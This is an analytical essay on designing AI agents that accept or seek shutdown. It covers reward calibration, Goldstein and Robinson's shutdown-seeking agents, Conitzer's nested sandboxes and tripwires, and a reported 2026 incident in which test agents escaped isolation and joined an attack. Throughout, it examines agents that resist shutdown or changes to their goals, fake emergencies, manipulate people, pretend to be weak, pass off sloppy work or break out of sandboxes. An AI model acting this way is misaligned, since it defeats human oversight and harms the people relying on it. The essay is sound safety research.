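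Errors may not be equally likely in both directions. Thorstad discusses a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that unfamiliar situations favour resistance. Suppose a patient agent has learned a reward function that makes shutdown its best option. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a reward function under which shutdown is no longer best. If there are nine such states, and training is as likely to produce each swapped version as the original, shutdown will be best at most one time in ten. A designer who believed this would set a higher reward for shutdown to compensate.

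Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained agents generalise from what they have learned. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone, even if it has never seen one. The argument is therefore a reason for designers to measure which errors are more likely, but it doesn't establish which ones are.

How soon the designer discovers the failure can matter more than any of these figures. Provocation tends to appear in the first run, and the designer can then lower the payoff. Resistance may stay hidden until somebody needs to stop the agent. Over 100 runs, the chance that somebody will need to is about 63 per cent, so the expected loss from a single blocked shutdown is about 3,170. One false emergency loses 210, which is much less than that, although provocation was the worse failure in a single run. But the designer must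 recognise that the agent faked the emergency to get shut down. If people blame a faulty sensor and restart the agent unchanged, they will lose another 210.

Erring high is the better choice, then, when the following conditions hold:

- The agent's cheapest route to shutdown does little damage compared with a blocked shutdown.
- Nobody depends on the agent so heavily that a sudden stop would itself be a disaster. The caution condition in *Human Control* rules out that kind of dependence.
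- The agent doesn't gain by disabling people who might restart it.
- It doesn't leave behind copies or helpers that keep running.
- People can tell why it stopped, and correct the payoff before they run it again.

Very high stakes don't always favour erring high, because an agent powerful enough to do great damage by staying on may be powerful enough to do as much before it goes off. Suppose a blocked shutdown caused a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 5,000. Resistance would then cause an average loss of 10,000 per run, and a false emergency would be trivial by comparison. But if there were a 1 in 50 chance that the agent would first disable everyone who could restart it, also causing a loss of 1,000,000, that alone would add 20,000 to *M*, and erring low would cause the smaller loss.

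## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

A designer can also make shutdown the only thing the agent values, instead of looking for the right payoff. Goldstein and Robinson propose this, with a barrier that keeps the agent from reaching its shutdown button until it has done useful work. They call the approach "beneficial goal misalignment" because people don't share the agent's goal and benefit only from the work it does to reach it.

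The same goal would work for an agent that makes paperclips and one that runs a business. Designers would change only the barrier to shutdown and the work that people accept in return for removing it, so most of the difficulty lies in the barrier.

### Barriers that double as tripwires

Developers who worry that an agent will learn to hack can use a barrier to its shutdown as a tripwire. They lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens to anyone who can break a cryptographic code, and offer to open the safe themselves once the agent has finished its tasks. An agent that can't break the code finishes its tasks in order to be shut down. If it learns to break codes, it opens the safe and presses the button, so people discover the new ability through a shutdown rather than through an attack on somebody's computers.

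Goldstein and Robinson's other examples follow the same pattern. Developers who want to keep an agent offline can publish its shutdown procedure on a website, which it will find as soon as it gets online. They can lock a robot in a room and put its shutdown button next door. They can also order an agent not to shut down, so that it must disobey to reach its goal. Each barrier targets one ability, and some no longer suit many systems. Language-model agents, for example, browse the web as part of their ordinary work, so the website would lead them to shut down at once.

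Ordinary tripwires depend on monitoring an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions, which it may try to hide. Conitzer points out that a shutdown-seeking agent wants the tripwire to succeed. It has no reason to hide an ability that opens the barrier to shutdown, because using that ability achieves its goal.

*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* suggests tripwires for subtler changes. One is a puzzle slightly outside the agent's subject, to catch an agent that has begun to think beyond it. Another is a puzzle the agent can see only if it understands its own situation. The post acknowledges that such puzzles may give the agent a reason to develop the abilities that worry people. Goldstein and Robinson reply that dangerous abilities help with most goals, so other agents would have about as much reason to develop them. They add that these abilities are less dangerous in an agent that uses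 them only to shut down.

In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson tried to remove the incentive by giving the agent a conditional goal of either never developing the dangerous ability or shutting down. An agent without the ability has already achieved this goal, so it has no reason to acquire the ability, but it also has no reason to work for its shutdown. The published version leaves the idea out.

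Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) reduces the design to an order of difficulty: finishing the task must be easier for the agent than getting past the barrier, which must be easier than killing people. This order omits frightening and deceiving people, either of which could be easier than the task. The order can also change as the agent improves, because an ability that helps with the task may help even more with deceiving people.

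### A weak sandbox inside a strong one

Conitzer's agent has the primary goal of being shut down, and if it fails at that, its fallback is to do the task people set. It does the task because it can't reach its shutdown button, so people don't have to promise it anything. Conitzer also allows a version in which people reward good work with shutdown.

The agent runs inside two sandboxes, which are software environments that limit what a program can reach. Developers deliberately make the inner one weak enough that an agent can break out at about the point where its abilities begin to worry them. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox encloses both, and developers make it as strong as they can. It can't be perfectly strong, because the agent has to exchange messages with people to be useful and might persuade one of them to change the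 computer it runs on.

Conitzer wants several ways out of the inner sandbox, each matched to a dangerous ability and easier than misusing that ability. One could be solving a set of puzzles about what other people believe, which an agent should be able to do before it understands people well enough to manipulate them. Another could be a single visit to a particular website, since any agent able to talk a user into something drastic could presumably talk one into opening a web page.

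These matched exits matter because an agent has most reason to manipulate people when it is good at persuasion and bad at getting past its barrier. If the barrier is a safe with a cryptographic lock, such an agent can only try to manipulate people. Choosing the right level is difficult. Even a weak chatbot can ask a user to click a link, so the website might release agents that pose no danger, and developers would be tempted to remove it. Conitzer accepts that developers may not get every such judgment right.

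The exits also limit what work the agent can do. A company that wants an agent to defend its network needs one that can find weaknesses in computer systems, and the agent would use the same ability to open the safe. A shutdown-seeking agent skilled enough for the job would therefore shut down before doing it.

### The theorem and its four assumptions

Conitzer asks what would have to be true for this arrangement to guarantee safety. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. Assumption 1 says that for every dangerous list *c* there is another list *a*, lower on every ability, such that:

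- (a) any AI that scores at least *a* on every ability can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try out an AI with scores *b* between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
- (c) that AI will immediately break out of the inner sandbox and press the button;
- (d) developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

According to the informal theorem, developers never create an AI with dangerous abilities under this assumption. To prove it, suppose they did create one, with scores *c*. By (b), they had already tested a weaker AI with scores *b*. By (a), that AI could break out, and by (c) it did so and pressed its button. By (d), developers then stopped creating stronger AIs, so they never created the one with scores *c*, which is a contradiction.

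Part (a) requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability, because overlooking even one makes (a) false. Suppose an AI that scores 8 at hacking and 2 at persuasion is dangerous. The list *a* must be lower on both, say 6 and 1, so the inner sandbox needs an exit that requires hacking and almost no persuasion. If an AI that scores 2 at hacking and 8 at persuasion is also dangerous, the sandbox needs another exit that requires persuasion and almost no hacking.

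Part (b) fails if abilities jump. If developers go straight from an AI with scores of 5 and 1, which can't get out, to one with 9 and 3, they get no warning. An AI's abilities can also rise after its evaluation, for instance when someone gives it new tools.

Part (c) depends on training. Conitzer imagines that an AI with an earlier instruction to complete all its objectives might postpone shutdown until it had done its fallback task as well as possible, perhaps making large changes to the world on the way. An AI that had secretly learned some other goal could also stay inside the inner sandbox and pretend to be weak. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their design doesn't really help against an AI that behaves well only until its release.

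Part (d) depends on people, who may have strong commercial reasons to continue.

Conitzer uses the theorem to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. He also considers a more modest claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never hurts. It could help even if developers overlooked a dangerous ability, because the AI might first develop a different ability that let it shut itself down. He doubts that anyone can prove in general that it never hurts, since an AI that escaped control might by luck benefit people. A more practical obstacle is that the added goal gives an otherwise harmless agent a reason to provoke people into switching it off.

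### Replies to the manipulation objection

Goldstein and Robinson divide the manipulation objection in two. A shutdown-seeking agent might harm people to get shut down, or it might get shut down so often that it is useless. They see both as signs of a badly designed barrier, and they mainly reply that people can improve the barrier after each failure. If an agent misbehaves to get switched off, designers can change the next version so that it gets less from misbehaving than from doing its work.

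They say a critic would have to show that effective barriers are impossible. That standard is too high, because developers about to run a powerful agent need a reason to think their own barrier works. Suppose the agent has 20 quick ways to frighten or deceive people, and its designers have a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. They would block all 20 only about 36 per cent of the time. With a weak agent, missing one may do little harm and teach the designers something. An agent more capable than its designers can find ways they would never have listed, and the first one it uses may do damage that no later version can repair.

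The second reply is a "slow shutdown", in which people cut a misbehaving agent's computing power until it is almost off and can't do anything to speed up its shutdown. The earlier agent that loses 0.01 per hour preferred a faked emergency, worth 0.58 to it, to a 40-hour task worth 0.55. If a successful fake led to 30 extra hours in the slow state, faking would be worth only 0.40, and the agent would do the task.

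This works if people recognise that the emergency is fake, but a convincing fake still gets the agent a fast shutdown. If people made every unplanned shutdown slow to prevent this, the agent would have a reason to arrange harm that seemed likely to continue until the agent was completely off. It may also resist the cut in power to avoid a slow shutdown.

The third reply is to use shutdown-seeking agents only during development. Developers would test their methods on these agents in the laboratory, then use those methods to build agents with other goals. Users would never meet an agent that wanted them to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the released agents would have no tripwire. The tests would also not cover the new goal, which may be what makes a released agent dangerous, and laboratory staff are as open to manipulation as anyone else.

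Such tests could still show how capable a system is. A reader of the Meeseeks post describes training a series of increasingly capable AIs that want only to be shut down, as a kind of fire alarm. When one of them gets out, the developers know not to build anything more capable until they can make it safe. Because these AIs don't need to do any work, the exits can be easy, which gives the AIs little reason to manipulate anyone. However, the reader doubts that training would instil the goal correctly.

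Goldstein and Robinson's replies are reasonable for agents whose tricks people can anticipate and survive, but they don't answer the objection for an agent that is better than its designers at influencing people and still can't get past its barrier. A more capable agent might get past the barrier and shut down at once, in which case Goldstein and Robinson say people should be relieved that it had no other goal. They also allow that no barrier may work for a superintelligent agent, and they suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs that people have already checked to help design barriers for new ones. But if a helper earns shutdown by delivering a design, it has a reason to make the design look finished even if the barrier wouldn't work.

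### What else training could produce

An agent that learns to value pressing the shutdown button can disable the shutdown mechanism and keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal of shutdown into the rewards by making the reward at every step negative, as Martin and colleagues did in their model. Pressing a disconnected button would then gain the agent nothing, because the negative rewards would continue.

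Training could also produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible. Developers run an agent through the same exercise thousands of times. If they reward each shutdown and then restart the agent, it could learn that more shutdowns are better. Goldstein and Robinson think such an agent would be particularly prone to entrenchment.

The agent might also learn the goal only for its training environment. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft argued that a general-purpose model trained in a simple world with a button would use the button there and have no reason to look for one elsewhere. Goldstein answered that developers can give language-model agents the goal in plain English. That avoids the training problem, but Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one of the things that shape a language model's output.

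Slime Mold Time Mold proposes testing whether an AI has this goal by giving it a chance to shut itself down. If it doesn't, developers know that something went wrong. If it does, they learn less, because an AI with a different goal would lose little by shutting itself down if it expected them to turn it back on.

Even an agent correctly trained to pursue shutdown may resist having its goal changed, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson therefore concede that it may not be corrigible. Developers could switch it off first, and it would welcome that, but it might object beforehand if it knew that they planned to restart it with another goal.

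Conitzer expects companies to train agents not to waste much time attacking the barrier, since customers will want agents that make good decisions generally. But a company might drop the shutdown goal to save the little time the agent still wastes.

People can defeat the design even if the agent works as intended. Suppose the inner sandbox holds any AI below ability level 5, and AIs become dangerous at level 8. An AI that reaches level 5 escapes and shuts itself down, so its developers, who wanted it to do its work, raise the barrier to 6. After two more such increases, the barrier is at 8, and the next AI to escape is already dangerous. Each increase may look small and reasonable. Conitzer says that raising the barrier without first studying the shutdown would make the original failsafe pointless.

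### Rewards for getting closer

Trying to train an agent to seek shutdown could even produce one that stays on. People who want an agent to shut down will approve of steps toward shutdown, such as closing its files or approaching the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* argues that if training turns this approval into reward, the agent may stop just short of shutdown and keep collecting the reward.

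Suppose the agent gets a reward of 100 for shutting down and 1 for every step it spends beside the button. With a discount factor of *γ*, waiting there forever is worth 1/(1 − *γ*), which exceeds 100 when *γ* is above 0.99. An agent this patient never presses the button, because it can collect the shutdown reward only once but the reward for being close indefinitely.

The paper proves a related result for a simple model without shutdown. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100, and goes back to waiting. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state gives −1 per step, the worst possible result.

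Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. The full cycle appears to earn 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. By the theorem, even slightly mixing a state's own reward with its future prospects has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

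This mixing can easily happen when a system learns its rewards from people's choices. People may prefer one short clip of behaviour to another because it ends in a promising situation, but the usual method assumes they are judging only what happened in the clip. The paper proves that if people compare single steps in this way, then given enough data, the learned reward consists entirely of future prospects, apart from a constant. The agent that values its button more than its shutdown makes the same mistake, since pressing the button is only a means to shutdown.

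In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar's argument about unfamiliar situations relies on the same difference between a reward an agent can collect once and one it can collect repeatedly.

Nobody has tested the argument about shutdown on an agent trained to shut down. Designers could reward only shutdown itself, but they reward progress because agents learn more slowly from a single distant reward. The paper mentions a 1999 method for adding rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. That method helps with hand-written rewards, but it is harder to apply to a reward learned from people's choices, where nobody knows how much of the reward reflects future prospects.

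### Many copies of one model

The goal also needs a definition of shutdown. The reader who criticised the draft asks whether shutting down a language-model agent means ending one calculation, ending the program that calls the model, or deleting the model from every machine. It is also unclear whether a compressed or retrained version is still the same agent. Goldstein suggested that an agent with a written memory is off when it stops adding to that memory. But a program can keep acting on a memory it no longer updates.

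*The Law of Stop* describes a recent case where the definition would have mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate, but the agents found a way to communicate. They broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

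If those agents had wanted only to be shut down, and had known of a web page that would shut them down, they would have needed only to reach the internet. If the goal covered only an agent's own run, each agent would have ended that run and had no reason to interfere with the other 1,199, but any agent that had failed to learn the goal would have kept running. If the goal covered every copy, an agent might have broken into other computers to stop them all.

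The narrow definition seems safer if developers respond to the first shutdown by stopping the other copies. They would need the means to do so, and *The Law of Stop* warns that stopping such a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

Running many copies also creates a selection problem. Suppose ten of 1,000 copies no longer have the goal of shutting down. Once the barrier opens, the other 990 shut down, leaving only the ten that nobody intended to build. Developers who then choose the most productive version for further training will tend to choose one of those ten.

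### Compared with neutral agents

Goldstein and Robinson argue that their design is easier to train than utility indifference. Designers would only have to reward outcomes in which the agent is shut down, whereas utility indifference requires an exact balance between shutdown and the agent's other goals. This argument is much weaker against Thornley's neutral agents, because they don't depend on an exact balance and Cullen and colleagues have already trained them in grid worlds and in two small language models.

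| | Neutral agent | Shutdown-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| What designers must get right | Lack of preference between short and long runs | The shutdown goal, and a barrier that suits the agent's abilities |
| When it works | Throughout its run | While work is its cheapest route to shutdown |
| If it gains a dangerous ability that nobody notices | It carries on | It shuts down, if the ability opens the barrier |
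| Reason to manipulate people into pressing the button | None, if training succeeds | Strong, if the barrier is hard and people are easy to alarm |

The shutdown goal is also partly less simple than it seems. Designers don't want an agent to shut down by any possible means, so they must also require it to do so without helpers, large effects on the world or attacks on anyone who might restart it. A reader of the Meeseeks post argues that anyone able to instil all this could probably instil the task directly and wouldn't need the threat of continued existence. The post's author replies that shutdown is unusually simple compared with other goals. That may be true of shutdown alone, but the added conditions are much like those designers would put on any other task.

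Thorstad objects that neutral agents lose gains that depend on running longer. A shutdown-seeking agent has a different weakness, because it works only to satisfy whoever controls the barrier. Goldstein and Robinson mention a robot that was supposed to learn to pick up a ball but instead learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that its judges thought it had succeeded. A shutdown-seeking agent has a similar incentive. On the earlier figures, honest work on the 40-hour task is worth 0.55 to the agent. A sloppy version that takes 10 hours and passes inspection 70 per cent of the time is worth 0.60, so the agent does sloppy work unless inspectors catch more than 35 per cent of it.

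An agent whose goal is to be shut down might also refuse to work at all. Another objection to the Meeseeks post is that people create such agents only because they expect them to work in exchange for being shut down. If the agents predictably refused, nobody would create them, and the agents would prefer never to have been created. The post's reply is that an AI capable of this reasoning should already have triggered a tripwire that shut it down. But an agent needs some reasoning of this sort to trade work for shutdown, so a tripwire that caught all of it would also catch the agents people wanted.

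The main advantage of a shutdown-seeking agent is that it can stop a danger people haven't noticed. Conitzer observes that agents designed to accept shutdown are safe only if people can judge when to stop them and then do so. A neutral agent that has learned to hack continues its task until someone presses the shutdown button, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent presses the button itself. People then only have to judge afterwards whether to restart it.

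The Meeseeks post raises one concern unrelated to control. If an AI has experiences, making it want not to exist could cause it to suffer. The post suggests that this worry probably comes mostly from comparing such an AI to suicidal people, and that an unmet wish for shutdown might be no worse for an AI than any other unmet goal.

### The lack of a direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained or prompted an agent to seek shutdown when a barrier stands in the way. Goldstein and Robinson report no data, and Conitzer's argument is also theoretical. Tests like the one by Biyani and colleagues measure whether agents stop when told to, which a shutdown-seeking agent would readily do.

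The closest work on a language model is by Davaripour, who gave the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B a choice between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The method alters the model's internal activity to try to make it accept shutdown instead of avoiding it, without changing its answers on other tasks. A model that answers STOP has accepted a shutdown that someone else proposed, but it hasn't looked for a way to cause one.

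Slime Mold Time Mold points to game-playing programs that killed themselves or froze their games. PlayFun, for example, died on purpose in Bubble Bobble and paused Tetris indefinitely. These cases are weak evidence for giving agents the goal of being shut down, because dying let PlayFun continue from a more useful position and pausing kept the game from ending in a loss.

The grid worlds of Jena, Agrawal and Sycara come closer to testing Goldstein and Robinson's design. Agents that received the same negative reward at every step did useful work when that was the easiest way to exit and ignored it when another exit was easier, as the design predicts they should. But those worlds contained nobody the agents could deceive or frighten, so the experiments did not test for manipulation.

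Conitzer's version needs little more than a prompt and two sandboxes, so researchers could try it on current agents. They could record how much time an agent spends on the barrier and check its finished work more thoroughly than it expects. They could also give it a supervisor who presses the button in response to a false alarm, and vary the length of the task to find when lying becomes quicker than doing the work.
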